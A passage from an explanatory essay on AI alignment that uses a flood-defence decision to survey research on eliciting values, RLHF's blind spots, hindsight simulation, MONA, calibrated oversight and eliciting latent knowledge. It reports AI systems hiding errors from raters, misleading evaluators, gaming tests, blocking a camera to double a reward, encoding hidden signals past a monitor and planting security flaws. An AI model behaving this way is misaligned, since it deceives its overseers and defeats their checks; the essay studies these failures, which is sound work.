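| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further. After adjustment, harmful approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so there could easily be no effect. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen. The salt reaches the eastern wells through this kind of chain, from the missing barrier to the rising sea to the pumps.

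These reviewers also had an easier job than the mayor. The two fullest screens showed them what the user had forbidden, so they only had to notice whether the action broke the rule, not decide how bad it would be. They needed facts about files and recipients that a monitoring program had on record, whereas the mayor would need facts about the 2080s. Even so, when Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor separately, it caught 107 of 120 violations, and any violation it misses never appears on the reviewer's screen.

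People might be able to state their values in advance, before they have to decide on a particular request. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tried something close to this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Participants supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages. One group of 35 first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

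Participants with rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreaching actions referred to them. A comparison group, who had no rules and decided on every action as it arose, approved 40%. The group with rules saw only the cases they had asked to see, so we can't tell from the experiment why the rates differed. An approval also isn't always a mistake, since a person who accepts $12 travel insurance may want it.

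How often people departed from their own earlier answers should worry a designer more. Before the simulated day began, Yan had asked participants about particular actions. In 56 cases, participants later received a request to approve an overreaching action they had said the assistant should never take, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. The earlier answer or the approval may have been careless, or the details may have changed their minds, but an AI that has to assign a single V to "reads my private messages" cannot tell which explanation is right.

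Approvals alone are a poor guide to V. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that permission decisions depended on the risk and scope of the action, its fit with the task, the person's familiarity with the agent and the setting. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If the mayor approves a stack of drainage schemes late on a Friday, the AI learns very little about how much she values the wells.

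### Values that people work out as they answer

Even with a good forecast and a complete description, the mayor may have no answer ready, because her values may still be unsettled. In his 1991 article "Value elicitation: is there anything in there?", the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff contrasts researchers who assume that people already hold a value for almost anything one could ask about with researchers who think people hold a few basic values and must work out what these imply for each new question. If people already hold the values being asked about, the researcher only has to word the question clearly. If they don't, they will still answer a clear question, and the researcher will probably read too much into the answer.

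*Elicitation of Preferences*, a volume from a symposium at Berkeley, reports that most economists have refused to ask people what they prefer and have inferred it from their choices. Psychologists, who are more inclined to think that preferences depend on context, mostly ask. Neither method helps the AI much in learning what the mayor prefers. She has never had to choose between a marsh and a suburb, so there are no past choices to infer her preference from, and her answer may change if the AI writes "move the eastern district to piped water" instead of "lose the eastern wells". Gregory and colleagues, who compared survey designers to architects, also list a more basic complaint, that surveys pricing the environment leave out important information.

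Decision analysts, who help people and organisations make difficult choices, reply that people can form a value if someone gives them a good procedure. A common one breaks V into separate concerns:

V(o) = Σ_i w_i v_i(o)

Here v_i(o) is how well outcome o does on concern i, such as drinking water or farmland, and w_i is the weight of that concern. The analyst finds the weights by asking the person about trade-offs, works out which plan scores highest, and compares it with the plan the person preferred by instinct. If the wall scores higher but the mayor instinctively prefers the embankment, she may have left a concern off the list, such as the beach, or she may have overlooked the wells when forming her preference. She then corrects the list or her preference, whichever is wrong.

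*Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* describes an attempt to divide the work in this way. In two forums, selected members of the West German public gave their values for long-term energy policy, and the organisers combined these with experts' assessments of the facts. The values participants gave through the formal procedure conflicted substantially with those they gave informally, but they were comfortable with the procedure and were eager and able to resolve the inconsistencies.

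This is encouraging, and suggests that the AI could question the farmers and the people of the old town as well as the mayor. It doesn't show that the participants already held those values, or that a different analyst would have led them to the same ones. Someone who wants to finish a long exercise can always make the numbers agree. A cautious AI would ask in more than one way and treat V as a range. If the mayor's figure for the outcome with salty wells varies between 40 and 65, the wall is the best option across that range, so her uncertainty doesn't affect the choice.

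*Rethinking value elicitation for personal consequential decisions* (1999), a paper by decision analysts, warns that this kind of analysis can be unhelpful when people cannot picture the experience a choice will bring, or when it doesn't help them discover new values. It endorses the organisation theorist James March's view that people discover their values best by choosing and experimenting. The city can't try out a sea wall for a year, but it could let one field turn to marsh and see how people feel about it. Even then, some of the relevant values may belong to residents who are not yet born.

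### When the answer is "I cannot compare these"

The mayor may go through all of this and still be unable to rank the two designs. An AI that recorded her answer as a tie and picked the cheaper one would be mistaking her inability to compare them for indifference. Philosophers distinguish the two by adding a small bonus to one option. If the mayor were indifferent, adding a free playground to the wall would make her choose the wall, but if she cannot compare the designs, she would still be unable to rank them.

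Benavoli and colleagues model the second condition, which they call incomparability, by giving a person several utility functions with no fixed rate for trading them off. Suppose the wall scores 6 points higher than the embankment for housing and 5 points lower for landscape. Adding a playground to the wall design raises both of its scores by half a point. The wall is then 6.5 points ahead for housing but still 4.5 behind for landscape, so neither design is better on both.

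They distinguish this from a case that can sound identical, in which a person has a single utility function but the options are too close to tell apart. In that second case, the AI can safely pick either option, because the difference is smaller than the person can notice. But if it picks wrongly between the wall and the embankment, the city could lose a great deal of something the mayor cares about.

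Forcing her to choose hides all this. In the paper's model, she settles the conflict by putting a weight w on housing and 1 − w on the landscape, and w varies a little each time she has to decide. The chance that she picks the wall is then roughly

Φ( [tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂] / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|) ),

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the wall's advantages on housing and landscape (6 and −5), t is the average weight on housing, τ is how much the weight varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With t = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, she picks the wall about two times in three. If the wall were instead half a point better on both counts, its average advantage would be the same, yet she would pick it every time.

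A perfectly rational person can look error-prone to an AI that sees only forced choices. If the AI is also certain that the average is right, it will treat a third of her answers as mistakes and build the wall without asking.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment training is flawed from the start because raters must usually say which of two outputs is better, but their proofs are narrower. The AI loses all reason to defer only if it is certain what the person wants, and an uncertain AI may still ask. They also prove that if the AI lets a rational person say "incomparable", no other action beats deferring on every count. The AI still might not defer, because the same can be true of other actions. The proofs also treat the person's preferences between actions as the guide to what is good for that person, so they don't help with a mayor who prefers the embankment because she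 has never heard about the salt.

An AI can still learn something useful when the mayor says "I cannot compare these". It can discard any plan that does worse than another on every concern, such as a wall that costs more and leaks. Then it should find out why she can't compare the rest. She may not have understood the description, in which case a better one will help, or she may be refusing to trade at all. Decision Research's *Choices and Preferences* describes Robin Gregory's work on distinguishing difficult trade-offs, where decision aids may help, from taboo ones, where others must respect the refusal. If the low ground contains a cemetery, the mayor may decline to put a number on it, and the AI shouldn't keep pressing her for one by showing her better charts.

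If she understands both outcomes but is torn between them, the AI can look for a plan that removes the conflict. In *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking*, Carenini and Poole drew AI researchers' attention to a shift in decision analysis from comparing existing options to starting with what people value. An AI that started with the mayor's concerns might propose building the embankment together with a pipeline from a western aquifer, leaving her only the farmland and the housing to weigh.

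There may be no such plan. Benavoli and colleagues assume that a person who doesn't find a new option better will keep things as they are, but that would leave this city with no new defences when the next storm comes. Both designs would also be hard to undo, because salt can linger in an aquifer and 40,000 people are unlikely to move out from behind a wall. The AI should then tell the mayor that, as far as it can tell, her values don't settle which design is better. The city would have to decide some other way, perhaps by a vote.

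## Feedback based on forecasts, simulated outcomes or plans people understand

A mayor who misjudges one question about flood defences misleads the AI once, but RLHF trains a model on thousands of ratings, so the model can learn to exploit mistakes that many raters share.

Most of these ratings are foresight feedback, in which people rate an action by their own forecast of its results. When the mayor gives a flood plan a thumbs-up, she is predicting how it will perform in a flood, mostly from the AI's description. The AI can therefore earn a higher rating by improving the plan or by making it sound better, and the rating doesn't show which it did.

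### Raters who see only part of the result

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF teaches a model when raters cannot see everything it did. In their main example, an assistant installs software and the rater reads the log. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the installation then fails, nothing about it appears in the log, and the rater has to guess whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. A rater who thinks it more likely that the assistant never tried will prefer the empty log to one with an error, so the assistant learns to hide its errors.

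More generally, suppose a sequence of events s is really worth G(s), but the rater sees only O(s), the part that reaches the log. The rater forms a belief B about what happened and values the sequence at

G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′),

which is the average value of everything the rater thinks could lie behind that log. RLHF then trains the assistant to maximise G_obs instead of G. Lang and colleagues prove that when the behaviour that looks best to the rater is not the best behaviour, it must have at least one of two faults. It may make the rater overestimate the results more, which they call deceptive inflation. Or it may give up some real value so that the rater underestimates them less, which they call overjustification. (Their example is a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going over last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next.)

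If designers knew exactly what raters believed, they could correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. The correction found the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. Even with this correction, some of a rater's preferences never affect the ratings. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so designers can't learn how much the rater minds the suppression by collecting more ratings.

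In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for the effect in real people. They used RLHF to train small models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs. They then paid people to judge the results, allowing three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. The training raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the models had barely improved. Approval of wrong answers about the stories rose from 41% to 65% with one version of the reward and from 47% to 70% with another. Approval of wrong programs rose from 30% to 48%.

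Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since cast doubt on those figures in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that the stories were cut so short in training that at least 86% of the questions could not be answered from the text the model received. The reward model, a program that stands in for the human raters during training, received no story. The model could therefore do little better than make up a plausible answer. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the effect disappeared. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

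So the size of the effect in ordinary RLHF is uncertain. We can still learn about the mayor from the faulty version, because a reward model without access to the story is in much the same position as a mayor who has never seen the aquifer. Today's models can also persuade raters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems changed people's views more than champion debaters did, and that people could barely tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate.

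### Rating advice after seeing how it turned out

One remedy is hindsight feedback, a rating that a person gives after seeing the results. Waiting for real results is slow, though, and it would be wrong to let people come to harm just to collect better ratings. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore simulates the results and shows them to the rater.

They define the two kinds of feedback like this:

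Foresight value = E_{s ~ b(· | z)} [ EU(s, z; θ) ]

Hindsight value = E_{s ~ P_W(· | z_W)} [ EU(s, z; θ) ]

Here s is the state of the world when the conversation with the AI ends, z is the person's state of mind by then, and θ is what the person wants. EU is the person's expected utility from that point, given how they will act. The formulas differ in where s comes from. In the foresight value, it comes from b, the person's own beliefs, which depend on z and therefore on what the AI has just said. In the hindsight value, it comes from P_W, the beliefs of a separate world model with its own information z_W.

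Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the AI falsely says that a certain model has it. The customer buys it. Both formulas account for the purchase, because z affects what the customer does next. But the foresight value also includes the customer's imagined enjoyment of an 8K picture, which the hindsight value leaves out because the world model uses the television's real resolution.

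This works only if the simulated result doesn't depend on what the AI told the customer. A language model that read the conversation before simulating the result might assume the AI's claims were true and describe a customer delighted with an 8K television. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The simulator may still be wrong, but the AI's claims can't make it less accurate.

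They tested the method on chatbots that advise people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each case the chatbot could see the features of three options, but the customer could not. An unsuitable purchase scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, with less for overpaying. A larger language model simulated the customers and raters and served as the world model.

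In all three settings, training on immediate ratings made customers more satisfied but left them worse off. One shopping chatbot ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' true utility fell to −0.71, meaning most of them had bought something unsuitable. Training on hindsight instead gave a rating of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely told customers that televisions had 8K resolution, while the one trained on hindsight correctly said that none of the three televisions did.

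Liang and colleagues then gave 200 people a shopping task with one of two chatbots:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to keep or return the item | 64% | 23% |

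People were about equally pleased with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought. A mayor who rates her AI adviser at the end of a meeting would probably have the same trouble telling a good adviser from a bad one.

### Results that are sixty years away

A television's resolution is already set when the customer buys it, so the simulator in these experiments had little to predict. It had to report a fact that the customer couldn't see. For the flood defences, it would have to predict salt, settlement and storms.

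Liang and colleagues do have a result about long horizons. They prove that as a simulation covers more steps, ratings based on it come as close as one likes to ratings based on the whole future. The value left out after N steps is at most

γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the best and worst that a single step can bring. Suppose each year counts 3% less than the last, so γ is 0.97. A simulation that stops after twenty years can leave out as much as 53% of the largest possible difference between two plans. After sixty years the figure is 16%. A simulation for the mayor would therefore have to run for most of a century, and the theorem takes for granted that what it shows her is right.

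An inaccurate simulator did little harm in the shopping experiment, where true utility was 0.12 instead of 0.18 when the chatbot's own small model simulated the results. Liang and colleagues argue that the AI has no reason to try to distort a simulator that its words cannot influence. But the AI can still gain by finding plans that the simulator happens to score too highly. Suppose it drafts a hundred flood defences that are all equally good, and the simulator's score for each is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 5 points on the mayor's 100-point scale. If the mayor chooses the one with the highest score, she will overestimate it by about 12 points, twice the gap between the wall and the embankment in the earlier example, even though nobody has lied to her.

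Errors that all the plans share are worse because drafting fewer plans doesn't reduce them. If the simulator lets the new suburb grow without limit, as capable models tended to do with exponential trends, every plan that attracts settlement will look better than it should.

Leaving the wells out of the simulation would mislead the mayor, just as leaving them out of a written description would. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture what happens in a process with many stages, and suggest simulations that adapt to the situation as future work.

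The hindsight formula treats θ, what the person wants, as fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when the AI can change it. In their example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob hates the idea, so the system loses 100 points for showing him the first one. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further one at 100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, and the converted Bob will approve if asked afterwards.

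Hindsight cannot correct for this, because the later Bob knows everything that happened and likes it. The people who live behind the sea wall in 2086 may love their suburb and see no point in a marsh they never knew. Today's mayor might count that as a success or a loss. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which version of a person should count, and each either encouraged influence that people would object to or made the AI so cautious that in many situations it could only do nothing. They also found that making the AI plan less far ahead helps in some cases but can create incentives of its own.

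### Rewarding only the steps that make sense to an overseer

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) shorten the horizon as far as possible. They worry that an AI could take a series of actions that are each harmless but together earn a high reward in a way nobody wanted, for example by interfering early on with whatever people will later use to judge it.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI in state s_i learns to choose the action a that maximises

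r(s_i, a) + E[ Σ_{j>i} γ^(j−i) r(s_j, a_j) ],

the reward for this step plus all the rewards it can expect later. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains the AI to maximise

r_I(s_i, a) + r_A(s_i, a).

The first term is again the reward for this step. The second is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The AI still learns to take actions that help in the future, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they should. Later events never affect the reward, so the AI gains nothing by arranging them.

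In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward if the tests were valid and correct, and another if the program passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, which bad programs could pass. With MONA, the reward for the tests could not include how easily the program would later pass them, and the model wrote better tests. Its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on tests it hadn't written.

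A flood-planning AI could do the same. Suppose it chooses where the city drills test wells, then proposes a design that the city judges by the test results. An AI that learns from the city's final verdict might learn to prefer sites far from the eastern wells, where the results would never make a design look bad. Each site would have a respectable geological justification. Under MONA, the AI gets its reward for the drilling plan before anyone has seen a design, so it has no reason to care how the results will make its design look.

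In the other main experiment, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera's view with one box so that they could push both in and collect the reward twice. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate, the agent had to plan a little further ahead to do the task, but there was still a range of planning lengths at which it succeeded without blocking the camera. The test favours MONA because they calculated the approval from the intended behaviour. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the contrast and begins to examine the more realistic case in which a model has to learn what to approve.

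A human overseer has a harder forecast to make than a program that already knows the route, because she has to predict both what the AI will do next and how the world will respond. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a version of this problem in ordinary ratings. A shortcut may be best for a skilled agent and disastrous for a clumsy one, so the right rating depends on how capable the agent will be after training. Similarly, if the city builds a barrier with gates that an AI must close before each storm, the mayor can't judge the barrier without predicting how reliably that AI will close them.

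MONA can also keep an AI from learning good plans that its overseer wouldn't approve. In the program AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have approved it beforehand. Suppose the best way to protect the eastern wells is to flood a farm with river water every winter, so that fresh groundwater pushes the salt back. If that sounds absurd to the overseer, the AI will never learn to propose it. The AI could explain its reasons first, but Farquhar and colleagues note that explanations give it more opportunity to talk the overseer into approving a bad step.

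Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval could come from a prediction market or a whole research project, so the overseer doesn't have to decide alone or quickly. Hydrologists could presumably follow the argument about the farm, but the city would then have to trust them to tell the mayor if a plan was likely to succeed for the wrong reasons.

### Adding outcomes or keeping them out

Liang and colleagues give the rater more information about outcomes, while Farquhar and colleagues keep observed outcomes out of the reward. The two methods deal with different errors, although they look like opposite answers to the same question.

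Suppose the AI tells the mayor that the embankment is "safe for drinking water". With simulated hindsight, she sees the salty wells and lowers her rating, so the AI learns not to make the claim. MONA does not discourage the claim, because the AI makes it in a single step and is rewarded according to what the mayor believes. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the AI still has an incentive to mislead her. They recommend dividing the work into steps small enough to judge accurately and using other methods to catch deception within a step.

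The reverse is true for the badly placed test wells. A simulator that relies on the city's groundwater data will have the same gap that the AI left in the data, so the simulated wells will stay fresh and the mayor will be pleased. Keeping the AI's conversation out of the simulator's prompt won't help if the AI also chose the measurements. MONA, however, removes the AI's reason to choose them badly.

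If the AI is honest and the mayor doesn't know about salt, a good simulation can show her what she missed. With MONA, she still won't know, so she will approve the embankment, the AI will learn to propose embankments, and the wells will be ruined even though no one cheated.

Farquhar and colleagues think their approach is safer for AI systems far more capable than people, and they offer an experiment as a warning about hindsight. A model had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on each loan from its own summary. They built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA prevented this when approval came from a language model that rated the summary, but the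 hidden signals returned when approval depended on whether a frozen copy of the model reached the right decision from the summary.

This is good evidence that feedback based on outcomes can reintroduce cheating, though it doesn't test the method that Liang and colleagues propose. The scores in the loan experiment measured only whether the decision was correct, and the harm was in how the model reached it. A rater who cared about discrimination would have needed to see the tone of the summaries as well as the results. Similarly, if the mayor saw only that a plan had kept the city dry, she could miss that it did so by pushing water into the next town.

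An overseer might be able to combine the two by rewarding each step separately and consulting a simulator that the AI cannot influence. Farquhar and colleagues rank approval based on simulated outcomes as less safe than approval based on a plain forecast, because an AI may learn to steer whoever or whatever acts inside the simulation. Neither paper tests the combination on people. It seems worth trying for a decision like the mayor's, since her unaided forecasts are known to be poor.

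### Letting observed harm set the level of caution

A third approach uses real outcomes, but only to decide how cautious the AI should be. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, start with an AI that gives each possible action a a score U(s, a). Several weaker overseers also score the actions, and the system picks whichever action maximises

U(s, a) − λ Σ_i |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|.

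Here q_i is the score from overseer i, and a₀ is a safe default, such as doing nothing. An action loses points if the overseers see it as very different from the default, and λ sets the size of this penalty. The overseers don't need to agree on what would be best.

After each action the system observes the loss ℓ, which is 0 if nothing went wrong and up to 1 if something did, and adjusts λ by η(ℓ − α). The target α is the rate of harm that people are prepared to accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With a target of 5%, one full loss raises λ by as much as nineteen safe actions lower it, so the system settles where about one action in twenty goes wrong. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss after t + 1 actions is at most

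α + [ (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1 ] / (t + 1),

where λ₀ is the starting value of λ and λ̄ is the value at which the AI always chooses the default. This holds however the situations arise, even if an adversary picks them.

In their main experiment, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent proposed three fixes for each of 300 real software problems. In about half the cases it had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in its most thorough fix. Ten overseers running on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed the fixes. With a target of 5%, the system accepted a flawed fix 5.0% of the time, and with a target of 10% it did so 9.7% of the time. The price was high. At the 5% target it solved 14.3% of the problems, barely more than the 12.0% it would have solved by always taking the most minimal fix, while always taking the most thorough one would have solved 29.0%. (All these rates are low because the agent had to work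 quickly.)

The guarantee depends on assumptions that the sea wall case doesn't meet. There must always be a default that causes no harm, but a city that builds nothing will flood. The overseers must be able to tell every other action apart from the default. Someone must also observe the losses. Overman and Bayati allow these observations to be delayed, but a delay of up to D decisions adds D/(t + 1) to the bound. If the city made one decision a year and learned each result sixty years later, the delay alone would keep the bound more than five percentage points above the target for the first 1,200 years. They also say that the method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls an average.

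It would work better for small decisions that the city makes often, such as permits to pump groundwater, where refusing a permit is a fairly safe default and the damage from a bad decision shows up within months. Someone still has to test the eastern wells for that damage, or the system will count every permit as harmless and become less cautious with each one.

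## Getting the AI to report what it expects to happen

Nobody can test the eastern wells today for salt that will arrive in twenty years, but the AI may already expect it. So before the mayor answers "Wall or embankment?", she could ask, "If we build the embankment, will people in the eastern district still be able to drink from their wells in twenty years?" She can ask this and understand the answer without knowing any chemistry, but she needs the AI to tell her what it really expects, and she can't check whether it has.

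Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report truthfully what it knows when people cannot check the report. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with a story about a diamond.

### A vault too complicated to follow

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that guards a diamond with many sensors and moving parts. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the machinery, so an AI does that. The AI relies on a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI carries out the sequence whose predicted video this second model rates highest.

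Some sequences are simple enough for the owner to follow, but others involve so many parts that the owner can see only that the video ends with a diamond on the pedestal. The video would look the same if a thief had swapped the diamond for a fake or put a picture in front of the camera. The owner could install more cameras, but a capable enough AI might find a sequence that defeats those too, and Christiano and colleagues don't want people to be in an arms race with their own security system.

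However, a predictor that correctly forecasts what the camera will show after a theft must in some sense have inferred the theft. The owner could therefore ask the plain question, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the owner can reject even an incomprehensible plan without knowing how the theft works.

The flood AI could have the same kind of knowledge. Suppose its predictor forecasts the readings from the city's monitoring wells. Under some plans, those readings might show fresh water for decades while salt reaches kitchens half a kilometre away. The predictor may have to track that salt to forecast the readings accurately.

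### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to get answers out of the predictor goes like this.

1. Developers train the predictor on recordings, and it builds up an internal picture of what is going on.
2. They attach a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads this picture and answers questions in words.
3. They collect easy cases, in which people are sure what happened. In the SmartVault, a weak AI runs the machinery for these, and any tampering is obvious.
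4. They train the reporter to match people's answers.
5. They use the reporter on hard cases, where people cannot tell what happened, and hope that it still gives true answers.

The hope in step 5 may fail because step 4 could produce at least two different reporters. One is a direct translator, which puts what the AI knows into human terms. For example, the AI might track what is at every point in space, while a person thinks only of where the diamond is, such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The translator finds which of the AI's points contain the diamond and names that location as the person would.

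The other is a human simulator. It looks only at the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer. If z is the AI's internal picture, a the actions and v the video, the two can be written as

Direct translator: answer = T(z)

Human simulator: answer = H(a, v)

In every easy case the person draws the right conclusion, so T(z) and H(a, v) are the same. Both reporters match all the training answers, so the training data doesn't favor either. If a thief leaves a convincing fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is still there, because a person would think so.

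A human simulator would give the mayor the answer she already believes. If she assumes that the wells will stay fresh, it will answer that they will, and she will choose the embankment, just as she would have if the AI had never mentioned the wells. The reassuring answer will also leave her more confident than she was before she asked.

### Mistakes in the training answers

The two reporters match the labels equally well only if people label the easy cases perfectly. Suppose people label 10,000 cases by tasting the water, and in 100 of them they call a slightly salty well fresh. The direct translator's answers do not match those 100 labels. The human simulator has learned how people taste water, so it reproduces their mistakes and matches every label. Training reduces mismatches with the labels, so it favours the simulator. Collecting 100,000 cases in the same way would not remove this advantage,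 because it would add more of the same mistakes.

Mistakes have this effect only if they follow a pattern. If labellers sometimes press the wrong button at random, neither reporter can predict when, so neither gains an advantage.

Christiano and colleagues think developers can deal with much of this. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another is clearly better. They could also train another AI to point out how a label might be wrong, and drop any case that leaves the person in doubt. A reporter that learns from fewer examples would tolerate a higher error rate. If it needs only 10,000, a rate well below 1 in 10,000 should do little harm. But dropping the doubtful cases leaves the ones where the salt is obvious, and the translator and the simulator agree on those.

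### Attempts to favour the translator

Christiano and colleagues looked for a better training method by playing both sides of a game. A "builder" proposes a method, and a "breaker" describes a plausible situation in which the method could still produce the simulator. One such situation is enough to reject the method, because they want a method that works however capable the AI becomes.

The builder might improve the labels by having a person run the vault, try to fool other people, and then say what really happened. A simulator that imitates an ordinary observer would get these cases wrong, but a more thorough one could get them right by checking for every trick a human might think of. It would still miss a trick that relies on physics no human knows. AI assistants could teach people the physics, perhaps through debate, in which two AIs argue and a person judges. Christiano and colleagues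 answer that even if this works perfectly, it may take far more computing power than training the predictor. They argue, for example, that a network that can explain why a protein folds a certain way could take much more computing power to train than one that predicts how it folds.

Besides penalising wrong answers, the builder can penalise complexity. This might eliminate the simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. The penalty works while the AI's model of the world is small. As that model grows, the translator may need a larger dictionary between the AI's concepts and human ones, while the simulator's model of human reasoning stays the same size. The translator could eventually become more complex than the simulator.

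Another proposal penalises a reporter for waiting until the predictor has nearly finished its work. The simulator seems to need the finished video, while the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed where the diamond is. This could fail if a thief rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is rigged, the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe, so a reporter under pressure to answer early could say "still there" before the thief has decided whether to steal it.

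Every proposal failed on at least one counterexample, though some made simulation harder. Christiano estimated a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists. The Alignment Research Center, which published the work, invited ideas from the public in early 2022, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but the problem remains unsolved.

### Facts that nobody can check in time

Christiano calls facts like the diamond's real location inaccessible information. He counts a fact as accessible if people can check it using other accessible facts, or if the simplest model that gets the checkable facts right would also produce it. For instance, people can check a prediction of what Alice will say next but not a claim about what she is thinking, even if a model needs accurate information about her thoughts to predict her words.

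Long-run consequences are probably inaccessible too, because developers who train a model this year cannot wait until 2046 to see whether the eastern wells turned salty. Training on short-term forecasts might also teach the model to make long-term ones, since a model that predicts tomorrow's groundwater by simulating the physics could run the simulation for longer. Christiano is unsure how far this kind of transfer goes, and the finding that capable models extended exponential trends past their turning points is a reason to be careful. Even if the transfer works, it yields more of what the model already produces, such as readings from monitoring wells, and someone still has to work out from those readings whether a family can drink the water.

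The city could try to rely only on facts it can check. Christiano compares this to a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on numbers it can easily measure. The company would use up everything it doesn't measure, including its customers' goodwill. A city that judged flood defences by next year's readings could deplete its aquifer in the same way.

### What correct feedback can guarantee

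For years, researchers discussed ELK mostly through stories and counterexamples. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) defined it formally and proved what feedback can and cannot achieve.

They describe the world as a set of variables joined by cause and effect. The developers can observe some of these variables, and the rest are latent. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers can check its answers about temperature, but they have no measurement of sunshine, so their feedback cannot depend on whether the sun shone. To solve ELK, the developers need a training strategy that produces an honest AI that can answer questions about every variable and remains capable when circumstances change.

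For a question about a variable Y, with D as the AI's answer, the definitions are:

Truthful: D = the actual value of Y

Honest: D = the value y that maximises Pr_A(Y = y | o)

Here o is what the AI observes, and Pr_A is the AI's own probability. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful.

Developers usually cannot see an AI's beliefs, so they cannot reward honesty directly. Friedl and colleagues show when they can reward truth instead. If the AI observes enough to identify the right answer, and is capable enough to use what it observes, its honest answers are the true ones. Rewarding truth can also encourage honesty in an AI that is sometimes wrong. For example, if an infallible video review later checks every call and a referee earns a bonus for each correct one, the referee does best by reporting whatever seems most likely. This incentive requires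 feedback that is correct, or wrong only in ways the AI cannot predict.

The trouble starts when the evaluator can be wrong, because a fallible evaluator rewards the answers that match their own best guess. Friedl and colleagues prove two results about this:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every fully capable AI will be dishonest. It will be an evaluation simulator, their term for a human simulator whose evaluator may or may not be human.
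- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce the evaluation simulator. This holds for any training strategy that has no preference among AIs that all perform perfectly in training.

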